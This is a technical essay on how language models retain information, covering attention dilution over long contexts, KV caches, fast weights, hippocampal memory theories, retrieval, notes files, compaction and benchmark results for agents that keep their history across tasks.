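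The weights also have to stay the same, because a new version of the model would compute different keys for the same text, and its queries would not fit the old keys exactly. The effect of this mismatch probably depends on how much the weights have changed. During reinforcement learning, DeepSeek updates the model while it is partway through many answers. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, the software then continues from the old cache instead of processing the text again. Successive versions in such a run differ only slightly, so this is not evidence that a cache would work with a new model.

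### Dilution

Even a token that stays in the cache can become harder to read. Softmax divides a fixed total of attention among all the tokens it covers, so every extra token takes a share. Suppose one relevant token has a score that is s higher than those of N other tokens, which all score the same. Its share of the attention is

eˢ / (eˢ + N)

This equals one half when eˢ = N, that is, when s = ln N. In the worked example from the first section, a score of 3 was enough for "Heron" because it had only two competitors. Against longer texts, the same score would do badly:

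| Other tokens | Share with an advantage of 3 | Share with an advantage of 6.9 | Advantage needed for half | Advantage needed for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2% | 50% | 6.9 | 9.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | 9% | 9.2 | 11.4 |
| 100,000 | 0.02% | 1% | 11.5 | 13.7 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.002% | 0.1% | 13.8 | 16.0 |

The required advantage grows slowly, only doubling for a text a thousand times longer, and training can lead a model to produce larger scores. But normalisation may limit those scores. The models in *DeepSeek-V4* normalise queries and keys just before attention. If this gives both vectors a length of √d, their dot product is at most d and the score at most √d. For a head dimension of 128, the limit is 11.3, which is too low for a token to receive half the attention when a million others score zero. For DeepSeek's dimension of 512, the limit is 22.6, which is high enough. Learned multipliers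 can shift these limits, and irrelevant tokens can also score below zero.

Half the attention is a convenient threshold, but recall can still succeed below it. If the values of the other tokens were independent random vectors with an average of zero, they would largely cancel out, and the relevant value would match the remaining noise at an advantage of only ½ ln N, or 6.9 for a million tokens. Real values cancel less completely because log files from the same server resemble one another. Some may also mention the server's old name, which would compete with "Heron" for the same query. Repetition helps, though. If the user had mentioned Heron 100 times, the mentions would together get half the attention with an advantage of only 9.2 each.

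Another remedy is to leave most of the text out of the softmax. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash selects at most 512 entries for each query and adds the latest 128 tokens, so the right entry is weighed against at most 639 others and needs an advantage of about 6.5. This helps only if the selected 512 include the right entry.

### What long-context tests measure

A model may fail on long texts for two reasons, dilution and position. Many current models encode a token's position by rotating its query and key through angles that depend on that position, so that the score depends on the distance between two tokens. Training only on texts of 32,000 tokens gives a model no examples of tokens that are 900,000 apart.

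Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Sparse Attention*, provide a comparison that helps to separate the two. They started from Qwen3-4B, which has a training length of 32,000 tokens, and tested several versions on RULER, a set of synthetic tasks such as finding planted items in long filler text. These were the scores at a million tokens:

| Version | How it handles distance | Entries each query reads | RULER score |
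|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention with YaRN | Slows some of the rotations | All | 1.6 |
| Full attention with DCA | Splits the text into chunks and reuses familiar distances | All | 40.0 |
| Recursive sparse attention | Numbers only the candidates it considers, so distances stay familiar | About 1.2% | 60.5 |

The larger improvement, from 1.6 to 40.0, came without reducing the number of entries that compete for attention, so unfamiliar distances were probably the bigger problem for this model. The further rise to 60.5 is consistent with less dilution but doesn't prove that dilution was the cause, because the last version differs from the others in more than the number of entries it reads.

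A 4-billion-parameter model working at 32 times its training length is very different from a frontier model. Makers of large models avoid the problem of unfamiliar distances by training on long texts. DeepSeek extended V4.1-Flash's training sequences to a million tokens for the last 11 trillion of its 45 trillion training tokens. *DeepSeek-V4*, the paper on the previous generation, reports that the strongest model of that generation beat Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, then one of the leading models, on academic tests with a million-token context.

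Looking up a planted sentence is easier than drawing a conclusion from many passages. LongBench-V2 tests the harder skill with multiple-choice questions about long documents. Each question has four options, so guessing would score about 25 per cent. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* gives results for three of the company's models before the final stages of training that turn them into assistants:

| Base model | Total parameters, without Engram tables | LongBench-V2 |
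|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 44.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 552 billion | 45.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 51.5% |

V4.1-Flash scored about the same as V4-Flash even though its cache is a quarter of the size, so the extra compression did no obvious damage. But V4.1-Flash is also a larger model with better training data, which may have hidden a loss from the compression. It matches or beats V4-Pro on several tests of knowledge and coding, but is six points behind on this test. Its smaller cache or its smaller model size could explain the gap. DeepSeek warns that errors in choosing which cache entries to read may still reduce the model's abilities in untested cases.

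Long contexts seem to help with actual work. When DeepSeek trained the model as a coding agent and raised the maximum context length to a million tokens, results on very long tasks kept improving. A coding agent has to both find exact file names and remember why an earlier approach failed.

### Learning from the prompt and learning from training

A model can often do more with a fact in its prompt than with the same fact in its weights. O'Neill and colleagues' experiment suggested this, but it also involved forgetting, because the researchers trained the model on other facts in between.

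Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, compared the two methods in the title more directly. They wrote sets of facts that a model could not have seen in its original training, partly by using nonsense words. They then either fine-tuned a model on these facts or put them in its prompt, and asked questions that required an inference. Some questions reversed a relation. For example, a model that had read that one invented thing was more dangerous than another had to recognise that the second was less dangerous than the first. Other questions required the model to combine two statements into a conclusion that neither contained.

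Overall, models drew such inferences more flexibly from the prompt than from fine-tuning. The reversal curse is one example of this difference. A likely explanation is that a question in the prompt comes after the facts, so attention can start from either name and find the other in the cache. Fine-tuning happens before the question is asked, so the weights must already encode what is needed to answer it.

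The advantage was not universal, as fine-tuned models could sometimes handle reversals when the facts belonged to a larger body of connected knowledge. Lampinen and colleagues also narrowed the gap by having a model draw inferences from the facts in its prompt, then adding those inferences to the fine-tuning data. The fine-tuned models then generalised better because the training text included conclusions they had failed to draw from the facts alone.

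## What would count as a medium-term store

By Thursday the name Heron is not in the weights, and the sentence that contained it has left the context window. The name has to come from somewhere else, but "memory" is too loose a word to specify where. Chang, in *Continual Learning and Memory (2)*, a 2026 post on model design, writes that "everything is memory" and that designs differ in how they represent and update it. Whether a memory would help on Thursday also depends on how long it lasts and whose it is.

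### Five tests

A medium-term store has to pass five tests:

1. One exposure is enough. The model, or the software around it, writes to the store during use and does not need to meet the same fact again.
2. It outlasts the context window. The model can still use the contents after the original text has dropped out of its input.
3. It belongs to one session or one user, so another customer's server name can't get in.
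4. The model can find things in it by content, without rereading all of it.
5. The user or the provider can clear it.

Weights pass two of the five tests, because they last beyond the context window and the model finds facts in them by content. The KV cache passes every test except lasting beyond the window, since attention can't use it for text that is no longer there.

The rule excludes rereading because of its cost. Software could feed the model the whole three-million-token history in pieces for every question, and the model would probably find the name. But at Anthropic's price of $8 per million tokens of new input, each question would cost $24.

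Clearing matters for privacy, and also because facts change. If the user renames the server again on Wednesday, a store that can't drop or overrule "Heron" will still supply the old name on Thursday.

The five tests set no minimum size or accuracy, so a small or inaccurate store can pass them. The store can also hold text instead of vectors, and it can sit outside the model.

### Two gaps

People who complain that a model forgets may mean one of two things. The text of one session may outgrow the context window, as happened with Heron. Or the user may start a new project in January and find that the model has no record that their company names its servers after birds.

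*The Missing Memory Hierarchy* (2026) separates these by treating the context window like a processor's small, fast cache, with three larger levels behind it. The first level holds material in active use that need not be in the window at every turn. The second holds the session's history, including earlier turns and abandoned plans, and removes material by age. The third holds memory that lasts beyond the session and removes what is irrelevant or long unused.

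The difference in rules makes sense. Han, Yu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Learning to Remember* that storing everything favours recall but accumulates noise and private data, while storing selectively can lose a rare fact that matters later. The noise is tolerable in a store that ends with the project, but a bigger problem in one that is kept for a user for years. The longer-lived store could also carry one client's secrets into another client's work.

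Closing one gap may do little for the other. A larger window would help with Tuesday's error messages but would not give the model any information about last year's project unless somebody supplied the text again. A file of the user's preferences would carry information between sessions but would not help with the error messages. Zhoubian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make a similar point in *Memory for Large Language Models* about recurrent models such as the LSTM. Saving snapshots of their fixed-size state, or using several states at once, mainly improves retention within one long sequence and does not give them lasting memory across sessions.

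### How surveys sort memory

A store for Heron should outlast the window but may end with the project. Recent surveys have no obvious place for it.

Zhoubian and colleagues sort designs on three axes: whether the memory has its own interface for reading and writing, whether it changes during use, and whether it is short-term or long-term, with no category in between. They count the KV cache as short-term and most recurrent states as long-term, even though software usually discards both when the model finishes. They classify memory by how far back information can still affect the output, and a recurrent state can summarise a very long text. A store for Heron would be long-term by that standard.

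Han and colleagues instead ask whether a memory survives the current conversation or task, and Heron's store might not survive. They mainly distinguish nonparametric memory, such as text and databases outside the model, from parametric memory inside it. They add a third family for the experience that agents save to improve, such as failures and reusable workflows. The parametric family includes the weights and the KV cache, although they note that a cache becomes long-term memory only if software saves it and reuses it across sessions.

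*AI Meets Brain* (2025) comes closer to the division between weights, activations and a third store by distinguishing parametric memory, working memory (the context window and KV cache) and explicit external memory. But its external class could include a shared encyclopaedia as well as one user's notes. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) classifies the forms of memory as token-level, parametric or latent, which also doesn't distinguish one user's memory from shared memory.

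Other surveys do include ownership. Zhoubian and colleagues describe a 2025 survey by Wu and others that separates personal memory from system memory, and *Anatomy of Agentic Memory* (2026) describes a review of more than 200 papers that uses the memory's subject as one of three dimensions. These schemes are useful for different purposes, but readers can't assume "long-term memory" means the same thing in each survey.

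### Fast weights

The idea of a store that changes at an intermediate speed is thirty years older than the transformer. In *Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories* (1987), Hinton and Plaut gave every connection in a neural network two weights, and the network used their sum. The slow weight held long-term knowledge, while the fast one learned quickly and decayed towards zero. They described the fast weights as a "temporary overlay" on the slow ones.

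Their experiment used the overlay to recover old knowledge. A small network learned 100 random pairs of 10-bit patterns over 1,300 passes, until the slow weights stored them all. It then learned five new pairs without practising the old ones, which damaged its recall of the original 100. When the researchers retrained it on only ten of those, the other 90 at first improved almost as much as the ten. Each pair was stored across many connections, so practising a few pairs pushed all the weights back towards their earlier values. The fast weights made this correction temporarily, and once they decayed, the network could recall the five new pairs again.

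Hinton and Plaut also suggested that a network could store a new association after one trial, as long as the association only had to last a while. This use is closer to the Heron problem, but they did not test it in that paper.

Ba, Hinton and colleagues (2016) returned to the idea for recurrent networks in *Using Fast Weights to Attend to the Recent Past*. They proposed variables that change "slower than activities but much faster than the standard weights" to hold information about the current sequence. They argued partly from biology that short-lived changes in synapses, the connections between neurons, could support working memory. Working memory lasts from a tenth of a second to minutes, which is too long for ordinary neural activity and too short for lasting changes in synapses.

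The other part was about capacity. A state of 50 units holds 50 numbers, but a matrix of fast weights between those units holds 2,500. Ba and colleagues tested this with strings such as "c9k8j3f1??c", where the network had to answer with the digit that followed "c", in this case 9. These were the error rates:

| Recurrent units | LSTM | Network with fast weights |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60.8% | 1.8% |
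| 50 | 1.9% | 0% |
| 100 | 0% | 0% |

The fast weights helped a great deal when the state was small, but made no difference once it was large enough for the task. A sentence stored in them would also fade within a paragraph or so. At the paper's usual decay rate of 0.95 per step, a memory loses half its strength in 14 steps and has 0.6 per cent left after 100.

Ba and colleagues also showed that reading their fast weights is mathematically the same as attending to every earlier state, in proportion to its dot product with the current state and discounted for age. They saw fast weights as a way to avoid storing copies of those earlier states. The transformer, published the following year, does store copies, so its KV cache provides much of what they wanted, without the decay, while the text stays in the window. The remaining gap is for memory that lasts days instead of seconds.

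Some current designs keep the two speeds but move them outside the network. *Continual Knowledge Updating in LLM Systems* (2026) describes Memini, an external graph of facts in which each link has a fast and a slow variable. New links work immediately, repetition strengthens them, and links that aren't repeated fade. If they fade too quickly, this rule could be wrong for Heron, which the user mentioned only once.

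### The hippocampus and the neocortex

The best-known argument for learning at two speeds in two separate places comes from neuroscience. Surgeons removed much of the hippocampus and nearby tissue from both sides of the brain of a patient known as HM. Afterwards, he had great difficulty forming new memories of events. He had also lost memories from the weeks and months before the operation, but more distant ones seemed intact.

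McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995), in *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex*, explained this pattern as follows:

1. An experience changes connections in the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, but too little for a person to recall the event from them.
2. The hippocampus stores a compressed version of the event through much larger changes, after one or a few exposures.
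3. When the person remembers the event, rests or sleeps, the hippocampus can reactivate the original pattern in the neocortex, and each reactivation changes the neocortex a little more.
4. Eventually the neocortex can produce the memory without the hippocampus. In people this can take 15 years or more.

On this account, the neocortex learns slowly because it has to find what many experiences have in common. Artificial networks do this well when they learn gradually from a mixture of old and new examples. If they learn new items quickly and in isolation, they show the catastrophic forgetting that O'Neill and colleagues found in a language model. A separate fast store lets the brain keep a new fact without losing old ones, then mix it into the slow store over time.

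Animal experiments support the idea that memories move or change form. Rats performed at chance when researchers damaged the hippocampus within 24 hours of learning, but did much better when the damage came later. If the brain simply kept one short-lived and one long-lived copy of each memory, the rats should have remembered less the longer researchers waited.

In *What Learning Systems do Intelligent Agents Need?* (2016), Kumaran, Hassabis and McClelland extended the theory to intelligent agents in general. They also argued that replay can favour experiences that matter to current goals, so the slow system need not learn from events in proportion to how often they happened.

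Later evidence complicates this division, suggesting that the hippocampus is more than a buffer that the brain empties into the neocortex. Singh and Schapiro (2026), in *Evidence for complementary learning systems within the hippocampus*, review a model with two pathways inside the hippocampus. One stores single episodes immediately and the other learns regularities over minutes or hours, while the neocortex takes days to years. Some theories hold that certain memories depend on the hippocampus permanently, and the computer model in *Hebbian plasticity in parallel synaptic pathways* allows for this. *The Role of Hippocampal Replay in Memory and Planning* (2018) notes that memories also stabilise through processes within cells and within single brain regions.

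### Keys and values in the brain

Gershman, Fiete and Irie (2025), in *Key-value memory in the brain*, connect this theory to attention. They propose that the hippocampus holds keys, which are used to find memories, and the neocortex holds values, which preserve their content. Because the two are stored separately, the keys can be as different from one another as possible, which makes the right memory easier to find.

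Gershman and colleagues conclude that human forgetting is mostly a failure to find memories that still exist. One piece of evidence is that people often know they have an answer before they can produce it. A key may have matched without retrieving its value. In another experiment, people learned where words appeared on a display. Over time they recalled fewer locations, but they recalled those as accurately as before.

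They illustrated this with a small artificial network that learned to tell handwritten zeros from ones with about 99 per cent accuracy. After it then learned to tell T-shirts from trousers, its accuracy on the digits fell to about 9 per cent. Mathematically, each layer's weights are the starting weights plus one key-value pair for every training step, so the pairs from the digit training were still in the sum. When the researchers amplified those pairs, the network could classify digits again without retraining. O'Neill and colleagues likewise found traces of facts that their language model could no longer recall. Forgetting is therefore a poor substitute for clearing the weights, because the information can remain in them.

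The paper describes its links between brains and AI as speculative, but they still give reasons to put a medium-term store's fast learning somewhere other than the main weights, and to design what the model searches separately from what it retrieves.

The comparison is less helpful on two of the five tests, ownership and clearing. Unlike a brain, which belongs to one person, a model's weights serve every customer. Replaying each session into them, as the hippocampus is thought to do for the neocortex, would mix Heron with the other customer's Osprey. A session store should be able to end with the session, whereas the hippocampus can hold memories for years. A provider may also have to delete a customer's memories, which people cannot reliably do with their own. Han and colleagues warn that deletion and compression in AI systems are policy choices, not counterparts of biological forgetting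 or sleep.

The proposed division between keys and values doesn't carry over neatly either. If the hippocampus holds only keys, the content has to be in the neocortex. The model's weights contain the word "Heron" but not the fact that this server has that name, so an external store must keep the value as well as the key. The store still depends on the weights, because its vectors are useful only to a model that can read them.

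### Applying the tests

Several existing mechanisms nearly meet the definition. One is the per-user adapter, a small set of extra weights that a developer trains for one user without changing the main weights.

| | One exposure is enough | Outlasts the window | Belongs to one session or user | Search by content | Clearing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Million-token window | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, though full attention reads every key | Yes |
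| Saved prefix cache | Yes | No, the same text has to be in the window again | Usually | No, only by an identical beginning | Yes |
| Recurrent state | Yes, but later text may displace it | Sometimes | Yes | Yes | Easy only as a whole |
| Per-user adapter | Only if software turns one statement into enough training | Yes | Yes | Yes | Easy only as a whole |
| Notes file | Yes, if somebody writes the note | Yes | Yes | Only with a search tool | Yes, line by line |
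| Search over a fixed library | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, by the library's owner |
| Search over the session's own text | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, passage by passage |

A purely recurrent model has no context window in the usual sense, so the practical test is whether it can still recall "Heron" from a fixed-size state after three million tokens of other material. The LSTM that Armeni and colleagues tested lost specific nouns after 26 tokens. Modern recurrent models have much larger states, but they must also compress their input.

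An adapter is a borderline case. A company that trains one on its house style and never updates it has merely customised the model. Han and colleagues count adapters as memory only when they come with a definite policy for updating, combining or retrieving them.

Document search over a fixed library fails two of the five tests, since the library contains nothing from Monday's conversation. It can pass all five if software saves the conversation as it happens and indexes it for this user alone. A search for "server name" on Thursday can then return Monday's sentence. So a store that meets the definition already exists. Anyone who says that models lack one must mean that such software doesn't work well enough or can't hold some of what a model needs to remember.

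### A skill nobody wrote down

Text handles the Heron case easily because one short sentence contains everything the model needs. Suppose that during the same week the server also raises 200 alarms, and the user marks each as harmless or serious but never explains why. By Thursday an attentive colleague could probably sort new alarms correctly, even if neither the colleague nor the user could state the rule.

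No single alarm teaches the model this skill, so "one exposure is enough" must mean that each alarm leaves a usable trace the first time the model sees it.

It isn't clear that a store modelled on the hippocampus would be the right place for such a skill. McClelland and colleagues describe patients with hippocampal damage who could still learn to trace a figure seen in a mirror. These patients were also as good as healthy people at judging whether new items followed the same hidden rules as items they had studied. That suggests the slow system can learn such things by itself. But Singh and Schapiro review other studies in which similar patients scored at or near chance on tests of which shapes, sounds or scenes regularly occurred together. Whether the hippocampus is needed may depend on the type of skill and how quickly a person has to learn it.

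A notes file would help a language model with the alarms only if someone put the rule into words. A searchable record of the session's text would preserve all 200 decisions, and the model could look up similar alarms and infer the answer. This works if the search tool's measure of similarity matches the user's. Two alarms may have identical wording even though only one came during a scheduled backup. Singh and Schapiro describe the same trade-off in the hippocampus, where separate records keep each episode intact, but working out what they have in common takes more effort as their number grows.

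An adapter or a recurrent state could encode the pattern directly, without looking up old cases. But if the user later realises they marked one alarm wrongly, software can delete that decision from a saved transcript, while in the adapter its effect is mixed with those of the other 199 decisions.

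## The argument that the store is missing

A program that saves a whole conversation and searches it for "server name" meets the definition of a medium-term store, and such programs have existed for years. People who say that language models lack this kind of memory usually know about them. Their argument, pieced together from several versions, has four premises:

1. The weights can't take in what happens during one session quickly enough.
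2. The activations disappear when the session outgrows the context window, or cost too much to keep.
3. Useful work depends on information that lasts longer than the window but belongs to one session or user.
4. Nothing else in the systems people use today supplies that information.

If all four premises are true, today's systems lack a store for some of the information needed for useful work. The argument is valid, so the dispute is about its premises, mostly the fourth.

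### Three versions

The software entrepreneur Steve Newman gave one of the fullest versions of this argument in Second Thoughts' *Why We Won't Achieve AGI Until Memory Is A Core Architectural Component*, written when GPT-4 was OpenAI's main model. He compares handing a task to a new colleague with handing it to someone who has worked there for ten years. The new colleague may be just as experienced but needs far more explanation, and Newman attributes the whole difference to memory. He says that a model's weights don't change after training, that its context window gives it no way to delete anything, and that databases and other tools sit outside the network. Attention gave models a good short-term memory because it is part of the architecture and the training, and Newman thinks long-term memory needs a similar breakthrough.

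Pink, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call episodic memory, the human memory for particular events, the missing piece for agents that work over long periods. They list five properties that such a memory should have and mark existing methods against them:

| Method | Long-term | Model can reason about it | One exposure is enough | Keeps the particular instance | Keeps when, where and why |
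|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed KV cache or recurrent state | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Document search | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Unclear | No |
| Document search over a graph of linked facts | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Fine-tuning | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Knowledge editing | Yes | Unclear | No | Unclear | No |

None of the approaches in the table has all five properties. Pink and colleagues propose an external memory that records whole episodes, returns them to the context window when needed, and gradually transfers what the episodes have in common into the weights.

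In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, described the knowledge in a model's weights as a hazy recollection of its training text and the context window as its working memory. People build up something like a context window during the day, he said, and sleep seems to distil part of it into the brain. Models have no such step and start again from the same weights each time. He suggested that each person might eventually have their own small set of weights.

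The three would accept different remedies. A better search tool wouldn't satisfy Newman, who objects to search happening outside the network. It might largely satisfy Pink and colleagues if it also recorded when and why things happened. Karpathy is asking for consolidation, so he would find even a perfect archive incomplete if it never changed the weights.

### The weights

Fine-tuning and model editing can both insert a single fact into the weights quickly, so speed is not really the problem. A more accurate first premise would be that weights can't take in a session quickly *without damaging other knowledge or mixing up users*.

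The first premise holds for the commercial agents in the experiments below, which all work with fixed weights. A critic can reply that neither problem is inevitable, because a provider could give each session a small set of weights and update only those, as several research designs do.

### The context window

The second premise has held up less well than the first. When Newman wrote, context windows typically held a few thousand words, and he doubted that larger ones would work well. He cited a 2023 experiment in which models used information at the start or end of a long text better than information in the middle. The leading models now accept a million tokens, and at Anthropic's price for cached input, rereading a nearly full window costs about 20 cents. Most conversations are far shorter than that, so the premise is false for them.

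The argument still holds between sessions, and for a session that outgrows the window, as the Heron project does. Even inside the window, an agent that makes a thousand tool calls with a nearly full window spends $200 on rereading, at 20 cents a call.

Pink and colleagues consider a much larger case, an agent that helps develop Linux. The project has more than 40 million lines of code. At a rough guess of ten tokens a line, the code alone would fill 400 context windows of a million tokens each, without counting decades of discussion about why the code is the way it is. Pink and colleagues want the computation for each new token to stay constant however long the history gets. This isn't possible with full attention, which compares each new token with everything before it.

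### What an agent can find out again

Agents already finish long jobs, sometimes with the help of saved notes. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5 stays focused across millions of tokens and improves its output by using its own notes. When it played the card game Slay the Spire, a file that lasted from one game to the next helped it three times as much as it helped the older Claude Opus 4.8. If the file helps, the work benefits from information that outlasts the window, so this kind of success supports the third premise and counts against the fourth.

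A more serious objection is that an agent can often look things up again. On Thursday it could log in to the server and check its name. Source code, test results and configuration files record the outcome of earlier work, and an agent that has forgotten them can reread them.

Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, measured how much forgetting hurts performance in such cases. They gave five commercial agents nine series of three to five related machine-learning tasks, such as forecasting electricity use or finding an equation that fits noisy data. One copy of each agent kept its conversation and files from task to task, while another started every task with an empty session and folder. The agents normally had 30 minutes per task and could submit as many solutions as they liked before choosing one.

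The researchers scored every solution afterwards on hidden data, on a scale from 0 to 100. To measure speed as well as quality, they took the best score so far at each moment and averaged it over the whole time limit, counting zero until the first valid solution. These were the leads of the agents that kept their history:

| Agent | Lead averaged over the time limit | Lead in the final result |
|---|---|---|
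| Kimi K3 | +21.3 | +0.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +20.9 | +7.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | +7.5 | −0.9 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | +6.1 | −0.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | +3.0 | +0.2 |

Memory gave the agents a faster start. A quarter of the way through the time limit, agents with a history led those without one by 24 points on average, but by the end the lead had shrunk to 1.2 points. Kimi K3 and Sonnet 4.6 produced their first valid solution about nine minutes sooner when they kept their history. Once Qin and colleagues subtracted the advantage of an earlier and better first solution, no agent did better with its history than without it.

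Most of these figures come from a single pair of runs. When the researchers repeated the comparison three times with GPT-5.6-Sol, its time-averaged lead varied by up to 7 points, more than the average lead of two of the five agents. The finding that most agents caught up looks more reliable than the ranking.

In these tasks, though, the data contained everything an agent needed to know. According to AI Engineer's account of a 2026 talk on a similar benchmark, an agent without memory has to rediscover what it needs each time. That is a fair description of work with a database or a code repository. But an agent can't rediscover a remark the user made once, or the user's reason for rejecting a design, unless somebody recorded it. The third premise is true of that kind of information. For information the agent can find again, a store saves time and money, which may be reason enough to want one.

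### Searching saved text

The fourth premise fails if ordinary text can do the job. Current products keep text in three main ways, and many combine them.

One is document search by embeddings, also called retrieval-augmented generation. Suppose the software has saved the Heron conversation, about three million tokens. The search works as follows:

1. The software cuts the transcript into passages of, say, 300 tokens, which makes about 10,000 passages.
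2. An embedding model, a network that gives texts with similar meanings similar vectors, converts each passage into a vector.
3. When the user asks for the server's name, the same model converts the question into a vector.
4. The software compares this vector with those of the passages and picks the closest few.
5. It pastes the text of those passages into the prompt, and the language model reads them and answers.

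The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths:

cos(q, p) = q·p / (|q| |p|)

It is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. In this invented example, the question has the vector (2, 1, 2), and every vector has length 3:

| Passage | Vector | Dot product | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
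| "We renamed the server Heron." | (2, 2, 1) | 8 | 0.89 |
| "The server returned error 503." | (2, −2, 1) | 4 | 0.44 |
| "Shall we break for lunch?" | (−2, 2, 1) | 0 | 0 |

Five passages add only 1,500 tokens to the prompt, compared with three million for the full conversation.

Document search resembles attention in that both match a query against stored vectors. But attention does this in every layer for every token, with queries and keys that the model learned in order to predict text. A document search happens once per request, or whenever the model calls the search tool, and the embedding model is usually trained separately. The search also returns words, which the language model has to process from scratch. Newman compares this to having an assistant read your own memories out to you.

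Search can also return outdated information, such as the name a user gave a server on Monday and changed on Wednesday. Storing a date with each passage helps if the model uses it. Dates would also supply some of the context that Pink and colleagues find missing from document search, though the reason for an event is harder to attach automatically.

### Notes

The second method is to let the model save notes to a file as it works. The software then either puts the file at the start of the next session or lets the model open it when it seems useful. A model with ordinary file tools can also correct or delete lines. This resolves one of Newman's complaints, that a chat history can only grow, so "do X" stays in it even after "X is done" is added.

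An early example is *CLIN* (2023), an agent from the Allen Institute for AI that kept written lessons while its weights stayed fixed. It was tested in ScienceWorld, a simulated environment with tasks such as growing a plant. When it repeated the same task, it beat Reflexion, an earlier agent that also reflected on its mistakes, by 23 points. On new tasks, lessons from earlier tasks raised its first-attempt score by 13 points, and updating the lessons as it went added another 7.

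Chat products use the same idea for individual users. ChatGPT and Claude can condense earlier conversations into a short profile and insert it when a new conversation begins. *SWE-Bench-CL and the Continual Learning Gap* (2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent Codex has a file of instructions called AGENTS.md, which people maintain by hand, and separate automatic memories, which the software keeps for 90 days.

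### Summaries that replace old context

The third method, compaction, keeps a session going after it has filled the context window. When the conversation reaches a set length, the model writes a summary of it. The software then starts a fresh context with the original instructions, the summary and perhaps the latest messages. Coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex do this automatically.

A detail has to survive every summary. If the software compacts at 250,000 tokens, three million tokens of work require about twelve summaries. If each summary has a 95 per cent chance of keeping the name Heron, independently of the others, the chance that the name lasts until Thursday is 0.95¹², or 54 per cent. If each has a 99 per cent chance, the result is 89 per cent. The real odds are probably better, because a fact that has made it into one short summary is likely to make it into the next. The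 name is most likely to be lost in the first summary, when it is one remark among hundreds of log files.

*SWE-Bench-CL and the Continual Learning Gap* notes that the default summariser is designed for brevity. The paper advises developers to replace the summariser's instructions with ones that specify what to keep, such as decisions about the software's architecture. This works for kinds of information the developer can list beforehand.

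| | Who decides what to keep | When the model sees it again | How Heron could get lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search over saved text | Nobody, the software keeps everything | When the software or the model searches | The search misses the passage or returns an older name |
| Notes | The model or the user, while working | At the start of a session, or when the model opens the file | Nobody wrote it down |
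| Compaction | The model, each time the window fills | Always, until the next summary | One summary leaves it out |

### What text leaves out

Defenders of the fourth premise have two replies. The first is that whatever nobody wrote down is gone. This is true if a product keeps only notes and summaries, but it can also keep the full transcript. At about four characters per token, three million tokens take up 12 megabytes, roughly the size of a few photographs, so limited storage doesn't justify losing the name.

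The other reply is that a search must know what to look for, and I find no equally cheap answer to it.

 

In Newman's example, his cable box is broken. While planning for the technician's visit, he remembers that the last technician had trouble parking, so he decides to ask his wife to take the car to work. A broken cable box gives no obvious reason to search for parking, and even a search for earlier visits might return the previous technician's name instead of the parking problem.

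The same thing could happen with the server Heron. Suppose the user mentions on Tuesday that it runs the payroll program every evening at six. On Thursday, at a quarter to six, they ask the agent to install an update that requires a restart. A colleague would probably object, but an agent that searches its transcript for "install update" may find nothing about payroll.

A careful agent could search for "Heron" before touching the machine and read everything the user had said about it. That would work in this case, but the agent would have to run a search before every risky step. Searching for the name would not help if the user had said "payroll runs at six" without naming the server.

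Building the memory into the network would not guarantee success either, as an example in Newman's own article shows. He retells a researcher's story about a model that attributed a shop's December rise in sales to an advertisement that had just run, overlooking Christmas shopping. The model had surely learned about Christmas in training, and its weights are part of the network, yet it failed to use what it had learned.

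### A benchmark for learning from experience

If text stores lose a lot of information, an agent that uses one should learn less from earlier work than the same model with its whole history in context. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) provides that comparison. It has 301 problems in six series, including 19 software issues in one code repository, 120 hands of poker against the same opponent and 90 radio scans. Each series has a hidden structure that an agent can discover only by working through the problems.

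In the database series, for example, an agent answers 40 questions about product reviews in a database with obscure column names. Prices are in cents for electronics and in dollars for other products. The agent may run up to 15 exploratory queries per question and scores higher for using fewer. Halfway through, the database changes, so some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

The main measure, normalised gain, compares an agent with a copy of itself that starts afresh on every problem:

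gain = (score with history − score without history) / (maximum score − score without history)

An agent that scores 0.40 out of 1 without its history and 0.55 with it has a gain of 0.15/0.60, or 25 per cent. Dividing by the room for improvement makes strong and weak models comparable.

The systems included full history, a notepad that the model rewrites at every step, and Mem0, which extracts short memories and retrieves the ten most relevant. Another, ACE, updates a "playbook" of lessons after each problem. Claude Code and Codex ran with their usual compaction. Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* page, the public leaderboard, gives somewhat different figures from the paper, so the table shows both:

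| Model | Memory | Gain in the paper | Gain on the leaderboard | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Full history | 25.4% ± 3.6 | 24.1% | $30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code | 23.9% ± 5.7 | 24.1% | $39 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Notepad | 18.2% ± 3.4 | 18.2% | $32 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mem0 | 20.2% ± 5.9 | 22.4% | $18 |
| GPT-5.4 | Full history | 20.1% ± 9.1 | 18.9% | $18 |
| GPT-5.4 | Codex | 14.6% | 12.0% | $27 |
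| GPT-5.4 | ACE | 8.6% ± 2.5 | 7.7% | $63 |
| GPT-5.4 | Notepad | 7.8% ± 3.0 | 15.6% | $14 |

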